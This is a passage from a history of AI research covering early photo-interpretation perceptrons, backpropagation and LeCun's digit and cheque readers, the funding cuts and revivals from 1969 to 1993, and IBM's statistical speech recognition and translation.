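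Engineers soon named this the *segmentation problem*. *Design of a photo interpretation automaton* (Holmes, Leland and Richmond, 1962), included in the CIA's *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963), described an attempt to solve it on an ordinary computer. For each point in a photograph, the program calculated the average brightness along a square frame around it. If the point was much lighter or darker than the frame, usually by more than two standard deviations, the program marked it as part of an object. A frame 8 points wide broke buildings into fragments, and one 32 points wide merged them. A width of 16 worked for the buildings but missed a seaplane ramp.

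By then the Navy could no longer afford the perceptron work, which was due to end in June 1963. The CIA's planners recommended supporting it, although they expected practical results to come slowly. John Cain, who directed research for Lundahl, wrote that month that the interpreters had reached a "performance plateau". Too many skilled people were spending their time on pictures in which nothing had changed. He also noted that all the learning machines needed somebody or something to standardise an object's size and orientation first.

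According to O'Connor, the CIA's photographic centre dropped the perceptron in January 1966, when it awarded a new contract for target recognition. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their famous book criticising perceptrons three years later, so it cannot explain the decision. Meanwhile, the centre hired more people to handle its film, and its staff soon grew from nearly 400 at the start of 1963 to nearly a thousand.

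O'Connor blames slow computers, limited storage and a lack of training images. The centre had plenty of film, but a machine could not learn from it until somebody had labelled the objects in it. The CIA had a backlog and took over as sponsor when another left, but the same obstacle still held up the work. This is evidence for a technical bottleneck, though three years is a short trial.

Julia Irwin's *Artificial Worlds and Perceptronic Objects* (2024) gives more weight to rivalry. It traces automatic target recognition to the American wish to act faster and to fear that gaps in photographic coverage might hide Soviet weapons. The two accounts are compatible, because interpreters worked overtime to give officials immediate answers, and a less frightened government could have let some of the film wait. The first report on film from aircraft was due within two hours.

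### The postcode network

The US Post Office had a backlog of mail. When it introduced the ZIP code in 1963, it predicted in its annual report that the code would ease the move to optical scanning (The Postal Record, *The ZIP Code turns 60*, 2023). Private firms developed character readers under contract. In 1975 the National Bureau of Standards described a set of images of about 32,000 characters from real mail, prepared for the Postal Service's research. Yet a timeline from the University at Buffalo, whose researchers helped to build the eventual system, dates the machine reading of handwritten addresses to 1996. The Postal Service had the letters, the money and some of the data decades before it had a good enough method.

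An important part of that method was *backpropagation*, a way to train a network with several layers. After each example, the computer calculates how a small change in each connection of the last layer would affect the error. It uses those results to do the same for the layer before, and so on back to the first. It can then adjust every connection, including the early ones that Rosenblatt had left random. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* credits a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams with popularising the technique. But *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) notes that engineers had published the idea in work on control theory in the early 1960s. It was in print at about the time the CIA was testing perceptrons, but the agencies with film and letters to sort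 did not take it up.

Progress was quick once researchers knew about backpropagation. Yann LeCun, who had worked with Hinton, joined Bell Labs in 1988, and within about a year his group had trained a network on handwritten postcode digits. According to Karpathy's *Deep Neural Nets*, the network had about 1,000 units and the data consisted of 7,291 greyscale images of 16 by 16 pixels. Karpathy believes this was the first practical use of a network trained from end to end by backpropagation. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) reported an error rate of 1 percent when the network rejected about 9 percent of the digits as too doubtful.

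The network was *convolutional*, which means that it looks for the same small features all over an image. LeCun's later network, LeNet-5, shows how this works. Each unit in its first layer receives input from a patch of only 5 by 5 pixels. The unit at row r and column c computes

y(r, c) = f(b + Σ w(i, j) × x(r + i, c + j)),

where x is the brightness of a pixel, i and j run from 0 to 4, w stands for the 25 connection strengths, b is an adjustable constant and f is a simple function that limits the output. Every unit in the same group, or *feature map*, uses the same w and b. If these strengths respond to a horizontal stroke, the map shows where horizontal strokes occur anywhere in the image. The next layer averages the outputs in blocks of two by two, so that the exact position of a stroke matters less. Later layers combine strokes and corners into larger shapes, and the last one chooses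 a digit.

Sharing connection strengths greatly reduces how many numbers training has to set. LeNet-5's first layer has six maps of 28 by 28 units, or 4,704 units. The units in each map share 26 adjustable numbers, so the layer needs only 156. If each unit had its own 26, the layer would need 122,304, and if each unit were also connected to the whole 32-by-32 image, it would need about 4.8 million. The complete network has 345,308 connections but only about 60,000 adjustable numbers.

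This matters because a network with many parameters can fit its training examples and still fail on new ones. LeCun and colleagues give an approximate rule for the gap:

test error − training error ≈ k(h/P)^α,

where P is the number of training examples, h is the network's effective capacity, which sharing reduces, k is a constant and α lies between 0.5 and 1. If α is 0.5, cutting the capacity to a quarter halves the gap, as would collecting four times as many examples.

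The group developed this design on the Postal Service's digits, so demand did influence the method. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989) recommends building knowledge of the task into the network. But the design's main elements came from earlier research. LeCun and colleagues trace the small patches to the perceptron and to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's study of vision in cats. They trace the alternation of detecting and averaging to Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron, an earlier network that had no comparable training method.

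The 1989 results also covered only part of what a sorting machine had to do. According to notes on *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, postal contractors had prepared the images beforehand. A sorting machine also has to read all five digits of a code. If it accepts 91 percent of digits, and doubtful digits occur independently, it will accept only about 62 percent of whole codes (0.91⁵). In practice, doubtful digits aren't independent, because one person writes the whole code. Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, found that programs that read single digits well could still do badly on whole numbers.

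*Application of Mathematical Morphology to Handwritten ZIP Code Recognition* describes a rival system that started from the whole address and compared shapes with stored models. It correctly read 45.6 percent of 1,000 test codes and misread 0.8 percent. Its designers thought even this performance could save a good deal of money. The Bell Labs group also turned to whole codes. Its system, described in *Reading handwritten digits* (Matan, Baird and colleagues, 1992), used a neural network to help decide where one digit ended and the next began, a small version of the segmentation problem that the photo-interpretation machines had failed to solve.

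### Reading cheques

Banks were also paying people to read digits, and they specified how good a machine had to be. LeCun and colleagues report that a cheque reader became worth buying when it read half the cheques with less than 1 percent error and passed the other half to people. Their system was one of the first to meet that standard on a realistic mixture of business and personal cheques.

The program first picked out areas of the cheque that might contain the amount in figures, and cut the writing there into pieces. A piece could be a whole digit or half of one, so the program kept many possible ways of grouping them. LeNet-5 scored each group against every printable character. The program then discarded any sequence that could not be an amount of money and chose the best-scoring one left. If its confidence in that answer was too low, it rejected the cheque. On 646 machine-printed business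 cheques, it read 82 percent correctly, misread 1 percent and rejected 17 percent. The previous system had rejected 31 percent at the same error rate.

The option to reject a cheque made an imperfect machine useful. Posteditors had to go through a computer's translation to find its mistakes, but bank staff needed to read only the cheques that the machine rejected. The company NCR sold the machine to banks, and Understanding AI quotes the journalist Cade Metz as saying that at one point it read more than 10 percent of all cheques deposited in the United States. The banks had a backlog and used the machine every day, but they had not asked anyone to invent backpropagation or convolutional networks.

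### Why digits did not lead to photographs

When LeCun and others tried neural networks on larger and more complex images, the results were poor, and many researchers moved to other methods. A digit from the postcode data had 256 pixels, a plain background and ten possible labels, and somebody had already cut it out and resized it. An ordinary photograph may contain several objects, partly hidden, at any angle and in any light, and each could be any of thousands of things. A network that can handle this variety needs many more parameters, and therefore more computing power and more labelled examples.

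LeCun and colleagues gave three reasons for the success of handwriting recognition: cheap computers with fast arithmetic, better learning techniques, and large databases, which existed for problems with "a large market and wide interest". Banks and postal services provided such a market for digit recognition, but nobody had yet paid for millions of labelled photographs of cats and chairs. AlexNet, which succeeded with photographs in 2012, closely resembled LeCun's designs of the 1990s but had 60 million parameters, compared with 60,000 in LeNet-5. The basic method had therefore existed for about two decades before the necessary chips and labelled images became available.

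Demand for digit recognition thus gave researchers somewhere to use a finished method and also led people to collect the data. Demand for automatic photo-interpretation was just as real, but it could not overcome the lack of computing power.

Intelligence agencies did use neural networks for narrower searches. Fortune (2026) describes one that the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, trained to find missile launchers in pictures of Russian forests. After the network had worked on that backlog, the office's researchers applied it to a backlog of mammograms, with the help of some 200,000 images from Massachusetts General Hospital.

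### Project Maven

In 2017 the US Department of Defense set up Project Maven to help analysts with large volumes of drone video. According to Spyscape's *The Entertaining History of Artificial Intelligence & Spies*, the aim was to identify and track objects of interest automatically, which is close to what Lundahl had requested in 1960. Trajectory Magazine's *The Algorithm Age* describes a contest that the intelligence agencies' research organisation ran at around the same time for programs that could classify buildings and land use in satellite images. In 2023 the agency responsible for military maps and satellite imagery took over parts of Maven. Its director reported "significant advances", but the details are secret, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much work the programs save.

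Maven began five years after AlexNet, so its sponsors could adapt a technique that university researchers had already shown to work. The backlog explanation requires the opposite order. The CIA's overload in 1960 was at least as well documented as the Pentagon's in 2017, and it led to contracts, tests and a larger staff, but no machine that could do the interpreters' work. Backlogs mainly determined who bought image recognition first and, for digits, who supplied the examples. They contributed much less to inventing the methods, most of which came from people trying to understand learning and vision.

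## Government money withdrawn and restored, 1969–1993

Between 1969 and 1993, governments cut funding for several kinds of AI research and later spent much more on the field than before. Budgets could change within a year, much faster than methods did, so these decades offer a rough test of the effect of funding. The test is rough because some sponsors, such as those of machine translation, withdrew after disappointing results.

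The Navy and then the CIA had stopped funding the perceptron, an early neural network, by January 1966. Three years later Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such machines could and could not compute. Many later writers nevertheless blame the book for halting neural network research for almost twenty years.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

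The best-known example of the limits they studied is *exclusive or* (XOR), a rule that gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a network has a single layer of adjustable connections, from the inputs x₁ and x₂ straight to an output unit. The unit gives 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than θ, where w₁ and w₂ are the connection strengths and θ is the threshold. To follow the XOR rule, the network has to meet four conditions:

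| x₁ | x₂ | Correct answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Because θ is at least 0, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ, which contradicts the last condition. No connection strengths can satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any that do.

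Adding one unit between the inputs and the output solves this problem. If this unit, A, gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, the output unit can follow the rule by giving 1 whenever x₁ + x₂ − 2A is greater than 0.5.

Minsky and Papert took into account the middle layer of Rosenblatt's perceptron, its association units. They proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of lit points in an image is odd or even only if at least one association unit receives signals from every point. On Rosenblatt's Mark I, that would have meant a unit wired to all 400 photocells. Training did not change this wiring, and nobody working on neural networks had a good way to train the units in the middle. Minsky and Papert suspected, but did not prove, that networks with more layers would also be "sterile".

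In *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran (1996) studied how the guess became almost as influential as the proofs. Olazaran examined both the arguments of the time and the story AI researchers later told, that Minsky and Papert had shown neural networks could make no further progress. Olazaran attributes this story to the rise of *symbolic AI*, the rival approach in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Its supporters had come to control the field's resources and positions of authority, and the story justified their position.

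The theory behind this comes from Olazaran's earlier thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), which starts from the idea that scientists can always interpret a result in more than one way. On this view, a controversy ends when one side has gathered more allies and resources than the other can match, and everyone regards the winner as technically superior only afterwards. The losing side then finds it harder each year to make its case, because new researchers take the winning view for granted. Neural networks interested Olazaran because the controversy over them closed in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s.

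This account explains the guess better than the proofs. No number of allies could have made a single-layer network compute XOR. But a researcher who accepted the proof could still either look for a way to train more layers or give up on the approach, and money and reputation could influence that choice. Papert thought the popular story about the book had become a romance. In *One AI or Many?* (Daily Papert), he retells it as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one of them natural because its features came from the brain.

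### The several discoveries of backpropagation

The missing training method was backpropagation, which researchers had found in other fields. It needs one change to Rosenblatt's design. His units were either on or off, so a slight change in a connection usually had no effect on the output, and the machine could not tell whether the change was an improvement. Backpropagation uses units whose output rises smoothly, for example

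h = 1 / (1 + e^(−wx)),

where x is the input, w is the connection strength and h is the unit's output.

Suppose that this unit feeds an output y = vh, that the correct answer is t, and that the error is ½(y − t)². The chain rule of calculus gives the effect on the error of a small change in each connection:

effect of v = (y − t) × h

effect of w = (y − t) × v × h(1 − h) × x

The second line starts with the error at the output, passes it back through the connection v, and multiplies it by how strongly the middle unit responds. If x = 1, w = 0, v = 2 and t = 0, then h is 0.5 and y is 1, so both effects are 0.5. Subtracting a tenth of that amount from each connection lowers v to 1.95 and w to −0.05, and y falls from 1 to about 0.95, closer to the correct answer of 0.

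Backpropagation's great advantage is speed. It finds the effect of changing each connection with one pass forward and one pass back through the network. Changing one connection at a time and rerunning the network would take 60,000 runs per example for a network with 60,000 adjustable numbers.

Besides the control engineers of the early 1960s, at least five people or groups published this method or something close to it. Seppo Linnainmaa described the calculation in his 1970 master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, because he wanted to know how rounding errors build up in a long computation. He did not apply it to neural networks. Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, was looking for better ways to fit models in the behavioural sciences and presented the method in his 1974 thesis. David Parker wrote it up at MIT in 1985, and Yann LeCun, then a student in Paris, published a closely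 related procedure the same year. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, who were interested in how the mind represents things, showed that the middle units of a trained network came to detect useful features that nobody had specified.

These people had different aims, and no agency with a backlog had asked any of them for a learning machine. Their agreement is therefore better evidence for the technical explanation than that of the gyrocompass's inventors, who all had the same naval customers. Anyone who needed to trace an error back through a long calculation was likely to reach the same mathematics.

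But the mathematics had long been available. The chain rule dates from the seventeenth century, and Werbos finished his thesis only five years after Minsky and Papert described the problem that his method could solve. Neural network researchers took up the method twelve years later. The wait for cheaper computers explains part of the delay, since even in 1989 LeCun's postcode network took three days to train on a workstation. Research culture probably explains the rest. Few people in AI were trying to train networks with many layers, and they were unlikely to look for a method in a thesis on the behavioural sciences.

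The revival cost little, but some of the money came from the government. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams thanked a private foundation and the Office of Naval Research, which had supported the perceptron in 1957. Curious people with modest grants had kept the subject going while larger sponsors funded other work.

### Lighthill and the British cut

In Britain, symbolic AI and robotics lost support. By 1972 the Science Research Council (SRC), which funded university research, was receiving more and more applications for AI work, and researchers at Edinburgh were pressing for a DEC10, the American computer that most of their colleagues in the United States used. The council's chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to specialists. The council published his survey with four replies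 as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill approved of automating particular jobs and of using computers to model the brain and the mind. He objected to the work in between, which he called building robots. By this he meant machines and programs that imitated human abilities, such as coordinating hand and eye or solving puzzles, without doing anything useful. He thought this work had failed to connect the other two and that AI would break up into separate subjects.

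Lighthill's main technical argument concerned the *combinatorial explosion*, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. If each step offers ten choices, there are a million possible sequences of six steps and a billion of nine. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore look only three steps further ahead. Lighthill found that programs overcame this only when people supplied a lot of knowledge about one narrow subject. The best chess programs, which relied on human judgments of what makes a position good, played like an experienced amateur at an English county club. A program called DENDRAL worked out the structure of molecules fairly well because its designers had studied the chemistry in detail.

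Lighthill was right about general problem-solving but too pessimistic about other things, such as handwriting recognition. He wrote that it "appears completely out of reach", but seventeen years later LeCun's group was reading handwritten postcodes. Their network learned from examples and didn't have to search through sequences of choices, so it avoided the combinatorial explosion.

The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that the research Lighthill condemned had its own aim, to find out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour. He doubted that the other two areas could flourish without this research. John McCarthy, of Stanford, had invented LISP, the programming language that most American AI researchers used. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he complained that Lighthill had named many authors but no specific papers.

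Technical results were only part of the reason for the decision. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, and that he had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council also seems to have worried about the cost of expanding the work. Agar quotes the sociologist James Fleck, who wrote that Edinburgh's AI researchers had attracted hostility from departments with heavy teaching loads. Given the same results, a council with more money, or one advised by a reviewer who valued curiosity for its own sake, could have kept funding the work.

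The introduction to an online edition of the *Lighthill Report* describes a "massive loss of confidence in AI" in British universities and at the council, which lasted almost a decade, although some research continued. American laboratories had the same methods and more money, and they did not produce a general-purpose robot either, so the cut does not explain why the robots failed. It did weaken Britain's position in the field, partly because researchers left. Hinton, for example, took his doctorate at Edinburgh, had trouble finding support in Britain, and moved to California, where he worked with Rumelhart.

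### The American cut

American funding changed for a reason largely unrelated to AI. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), known until 1972 as ARPA, had paid a few leading university laboratories to do largely what they liked. In 1969 Senator Mike Mansfield, who thought the Department of Defense was out of control in Vietnam, persuaded Congress to bar the department from doing basic research. Congress repealed the rule a year later, but the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply (Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). Adjusted for inflation, DARPA's funding fell steadily from 1970 to 1976.

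George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, required each AI project to have milestones and a practical use. When researchers told him their work was too complicated to explain to outsiders, he studied it himself and often concluded that it had no clear aim. In the early 1970s, about 60 percent of the computing office's money had gone to basic research and 40 percent to applied work. Under Heilmeier, those shares roughly reversed. He promoted a simulated naval command centre and computers designed to run LISP, and he cut speech research when it missed its targets.

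The Mansfield rule is this period's closest example of a change in funding without a change in technique. It certainly affected the direction of research. A DARPA manager recalled that the agency began to stress AI's possible uses in its submissions to Congress and to leave out the theory. It is harder to say whether the rule slowed AI's progress. Heilmeier's own cuts followed disappointing work, so the effects of politics and technical failure are difficult to separate after 1975. Computers were also still very slow. Roland and Shiman quote an estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per second, about fifty billion times as many as a computer could manage at the end of the 1970s. Such a crude comparison proves little, but it suggests that a larger budget for theory would not have been enough.

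### Japan's Fifth Generation and Britain's reply

Large sums returned to AI after October 1981, when Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year programme to build a "fifth generation" of computers. The four earlier generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and chips with very large numbers of components. The new machines were supposed to reason. Japan wanted to challenge the American lead in computing and to answer the accusation that it lived off imported knowledge. The project ran from 1982 to 1992, cost ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993).

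Its engineers chose *logic programming*, in which the programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. If the programmer states that Anna is Ben's mother, that Ben is Clara's father, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can conclude that Anna is Clara's grandmother. Several rules may apply at once, so the team built *parallel* computers, whose many processors could follow different lines of reasoning at the same time.

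The computers worked, and Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the team for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and for the enormous gains in speed from parallelism. But the programme did not produce a thinking computer or a commercial success. Its special machines had to compete with ordinary workstations, which manufacturers sold in large numbers and improved every year. And a logic program can draw conclusions only from the facts and rules it is given, which people still had to write down, however fast the machines were.

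Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that the aim was basic research for the benefit of all countries, not industrial competitiveness. This is partly fair, since the project's planners did want original research and meant to share it. But they had also spoken of integrated systems suited to the main computer applications of the 1990s, and the project fell short of that goal. It ran for ten years after it was planned, but Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the most valuable part was the planning itself, which brought Japan's leading experts together to agree on the future of computing.

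Japan's announcement did more to restore British funding than any answer to Lighthill's arguments. In 1982 two Cambridge academics, Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, recommended a significant increase in Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Lighthill objected in a letter to the research council that AI would dabble in the prospering neurosciences at the expense of struggling British industry. In 1983 the government nevertheless set up the Alvey programme, named after John Alvey of British Telecom, who had chaired the committee that proposed it. It was to cost about £350 million over five years, with industry paying £150 million.

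Alvey covered chip design, software engineering, how people use computers, and *knowledge-based systems*, programs that apply rules obtained from human specialists. It trained researchers and got universities and rival companies to work together. But it funded research well before the product stage and left companies to pay for developing the results. British computer manufacturers did not catch up, and in 1990 Fujitsu of Japan bought 80 percent of ICL, the largest of them. The science had also changed less than the budget. Knowledge-based systems needed detailed information about a narrow subject, as Lighthill had said useful programs would, and in 1986 he told an interviewer that AI had developed "very much as I forecast".

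### Strategic Computing

The American response was larger. Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA spent just over $1 billion on its Strategic Computing programme, which aimed to develop chips, parallel computers and AI software together and combine them in intelligent machines. Roland and Shiman write that the Japanese challenge alarmed many members of Congress more than the Soviet Union did, and that researchers used it to obtain funds. But Japan was only part of the motive. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, had made a larger budget a condition of taking the job in 1979, two years before the Japanese announcement. He believed that chips, computer designs and AI were all ready for rapid progress.

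Both explanations of technical change had supporters inside DARPA. Kahn wanted to fund promising technology and see what it made possible, while the agency's director, Robert Cooper, wanted to begin with a customer. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes how Cooper won over Washington by promising specific applications, although Kahn thought it foolish to make such promises about such uncertain research. DARPA's formal plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), accommodated both men by referring to "critical problems in defense" and to the opportunity created by recent advances. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* points out that each of the main armed services had an application meant to appeal to it.

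The parts of the programme turned out very differently:

| Part | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | A robotic vehicle for the Army | DARPA cancelled it, though related research vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University continued |
| Pilot's Associate | A computer assistant for Air Force pilots | Some useful components, then cancellation |
| Battle Management | Planning software for the Navy | Two working systems |
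| Expert systems | One general program that could apply specialists' rules in any field | Researchers could not combine the necessary abilities in one program |
| Speech and language | Programs that understand spoken and written English | Met or exceeded the targets set in 1983 |
| Parallel computers | Much faster machines | Worked in practice, but were very hard to program for most tasks |

Roland and Shiman partly blame poor coordination for the failure. The programme went through at least eight management schemes, and few of the managers stayed long. A law to reduce the federal deficit also led to cuts in 1986 and 1987, which fell heavily on the programme because President Reagan had protected his missile defence project. One director spent much of his two years trying to get the money back. His successor, Jack Schwartz, refused to keep funding expert systems that showed little promise.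 In Hughes's terms, he left the reverse salients uncorrected, and the applications could not work until they were corrected.

But better management would probably not have saved the vehicle, because nobody had a method that could reliably turn the millions of data points from its cameras into a coherent picture of a road. Speech researchers, who also had DARPA's shared tests, succeeded under the same agency in the same years. The two efforts did not receive equal sums, so this is not a controlled comparison, but money alone does not easily explain the difference. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme "went where the technology allowed". *ARPA and SCI* likewise attributes the mixed results to bottlenecks that perhaps nobody could have overcome at the time.

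DARPA had planned the programme around expert systems and faster computers, and neural networks played only a small part in it, although interest in them revived midway through. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon used backpropagation, a method from outside the programme, to train a small network to steer one of the university's vehicles. The network learned from examples of driving, so it did not need hand-written rules for finding the edges of a road.

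Supporters of such programmes reply that they should not be judged by the machines they promised. Kahn wanted to rebuild a research community that he thought had been short of money since the mid-1970s, and he had some success. A DARPA service called MOSIS manufactured chips from university researchers' designs, so that students could test their own circuits. The Fifth Generation gave its young engineers experience of building parallel computers. DART, a logistics program that came out of Strategic Computing, is said to have helped enough in the Gulf War of 1991 to repay everything DARPA had spent on AI in the programme. That claim is hard to check, but the training and the chip service were real benefits, whether or not anyone had chosen the right method. These benefits do not show, however, that the engineers would otherwise have lacked work or teachers.

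The planners also missed two of the decade's most important developments, networking and the personal computer. They left networking out of the programme until the late 1980s, and Bowen notes in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee was meanwhile developing the World Wide Web with almost no financial support. Most of DARPA's computer experts looked down on the personal computer. Competition in that market eventually paid for far more research and development than Strategic Computing's $1 billion, and the customers were not trying to build intelligent machines.

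## Speech recognition and the turn to shared tests, 1969–2007

Speech recognition was one of the successes of Strategic Computing, the DARPA programme that failed to produce a robotic vehicle. DARPA set speech researchers a shared task and compared their rival programs by score. Koch and Peterson (2024) argue in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that this system of shared tests, which DARPA imposed from outside, made AI's later progress possible. If they are right, the decisive cause was a change in research culture, and the government's rules mattered more than the size of its grants.

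### Pierce's letter and the first speech programme

In 1969 John Pierce, who had led the ALPAC inquiry into machine translation, attacked speech recognition in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He compared its appeal to sponsors to the appeal of schemes for turning water into gasoline. He wrote that researchers built elaborate programs that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything certain from them. He called their work "an experience, not an experiment". In *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman (2010) thinks the letter did even more damage than ALPAC's report.

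Pierce also argued on technical grounds that people don't hear every word distinctly and guess much of what a speaker says. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, recounts Pierce's example of a noisy train, where native speakers of English can follow a conversation that fluent foreigners cannot. Pierce concluded that a machine able to type whatever people said would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Programs of the time could recognise about 100 words with 95 percent accuracy.

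Bell Labs, where Pierce was a senior executive, stopped its speech recognition research for several years. Most other American groups worked only on small vocabularies or left the field. But Pierce did not deter every sponsor. In 1971 ARPA, as DARPA was then called, began a programme in "speech understanding", and he may even have influenced its direction. In *Divination Engines*, the historian Xiaochang Li argues that his demand for linguistic knowledge opened speech research to AI, according to Green (2026) in the review *Xiaochang Li, Divination Engines*. Most of ARPA's contractors wrote explicit rules for grammar and meaning.

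Frederick Jelinek, who ran a rival group at IBM, recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009) that the sponsors declared the programme a success because it "met its goals", whereas Heilmeier, DARPA's director, cut speech research for missing its targets. Jelinek thought the best system was clearly Dragon, which graduate students James and Janet Baker had built using statistical methods. He was not a neutral judge, since he used similar methods and later hired them both.

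### IBM's statistical approach

According to Jelinek, IBM worried that computers would soon be powerful enough for every customer and that its business would dry up. Somebody suggested speech recognition because it would use a great deal of computing, and a task force recommended a research group in 1971. IBM therefore took up the problem to create demand for its machines, not to clear a backlog of recordings.

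Jelinek took charge of the group in 1972. He had trained in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels, and he treated speech as such a message. The speaker has some words W in mind, the voice and the microphone turn them into sounds A, and the computer looks for the words that most probably produced those sounds:

Ŵ = arg max P(W | A) = arg max P(A | W) × P(W).

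Here "arg max" means the W that makes the expression largest. P(A | W) is the probability of hearing those sounds if the speaker said W, and P(W) is the probability that anyone would say W. The second step uses Bayes's rule, P(W | A) = P(A | W) × P(W) / P(A), and drops P(A) because it is the same for every candidate.

Suppose that someone dictates "sign the lease" and slurs the last word. With invented figures, the computer might compare three candidates like this:

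| Words W | P(A given W) | P(W) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign the leash | 0.030 | 2 in a million | 0.06 in a million |
| sign the least | 0.025 | 1 in a million | 0.025 in a million |
| sign the lease | 0.020 | 50 in a million | 1 in a million |

The computer chooses "lease", although that word fits the sounds worst, because "lease" appears with "sign" more often than "leash" does. Like Pierce's passengers on the train, it guesses from context, but it relies on word frequencies and doesn't understand the words.

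To estimate P(A | W), the group cut recordings into slices a hundredth of a second long and labelled each with one of 200 standard sounds. It represented each word by a *hidden Markov model*, a chain of states through which the voice passes. At each step the model stays in its state or moves on, and it produces the standard sounds with certain probabilities. The states are hidden because the computer observes only the sounds. The computer estimates the probabilities from recordings, so nobody has to describe how each word sounds.

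Estimating P(W) was harder. A linguist in the group promised to "just make a little grammar" but never did, and the group settled for *trigrams*, sequences of three words, and counted how often each occurred in a collection of text. If "sign the" occurs 200 times and "lease" follows it 10 times, the estimated probability of "lease" after those two words is 10/200, or 0.05.

With this rule alone, a sequence missing from the text, such as "sign the waiver", would have a probability of zero, and the computer could never recognise it. The group therefore mixed in the frequencies of shorter sequences:

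P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃),

where f is a frequency in the text and the weights λ add up to 1. Let the weights be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If "waiver" is one in 1,000 of the words that follow "the" and one in 10,000 of all words, its probability after "sign the" is 0 + 0.0003 + 0.00001, or 0.00031. That is small, but enough for the computer to choose it when the sounds fit well.

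Most linguists and AI researchers thought this approach was mistaken. Noam Chomsky had argued in 1957 that a statistical model could not distinguish a grammatical nonsense sentence from an ungrammatical one if neither had ever occurred. Later work showed that this was false of statistical models in general, but the argument was very influential. In 1969 Chomsky called the probability of a sentence an "entirely useless" notion (quoted in Ney, 2012, *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*). Even Jelinek's group felt sure that a grammatical model would eventually beat trigrams, and in 1987 it paid for a large collection of sentences marked with their grammar so that a computer could learn such a model from them.

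By 1984 the group had a system that took dictation of office letters in real time, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. *Real-Time, Isolated-Word, Speech Recognition System for Dictation Transcription* (1984) reports that it typically got more than 94 percent of those words right. Users had to pause between words and train the system on their own voices. Still, IBM had shown that the method worked before DARPA introduced its tests.

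The idea of predicting text from counts was much older. The Russian mathematician Andrei Markov illustrated it in 1913 with the letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, as Li recounts in *Read an Excerpt from "Divination Engines"*. In the 1970s, IBM lacked enough machine-readable text. Li concludes that the company's methods "were adopted before there was the data to implement them" and then increased the demand for data. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Signal Symbol Measure Model*, a summary of her research, gives the group's motto as "There's no data like more data". The technical bottleneck in this case was a shortage of data created by the choice of method.

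### Translation from parliamentary records

In 1987 the group applied the same formula to translation. To translate a French sentence F, the computer looked for

Ê = arg max P(F | E) × P(E),

where E is an English sentence. The formula treats the French speaker as having thought in English and then translated the thought. P(E) favours natural English, and P(F | E) favours sentences that could have given rise to the French. If *maison* keeps turning up where the English version has "house", the program raises the probability of that pairing.

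To estimate these probabilities, the group needed a large amount of text that people had already translated. They used the proceedings of Canada's parliament, which were published in English and French. The parliament's translators had done this work for politicians and the public, but it also gave the researchers a correct translation of every sentence, which the unread Russian journals of the 1950s had lacked. None of the researchers spoke French when they began, and nobody had asked them to clear a backlog of French documents. They chose French because it was close to English and the data existed.

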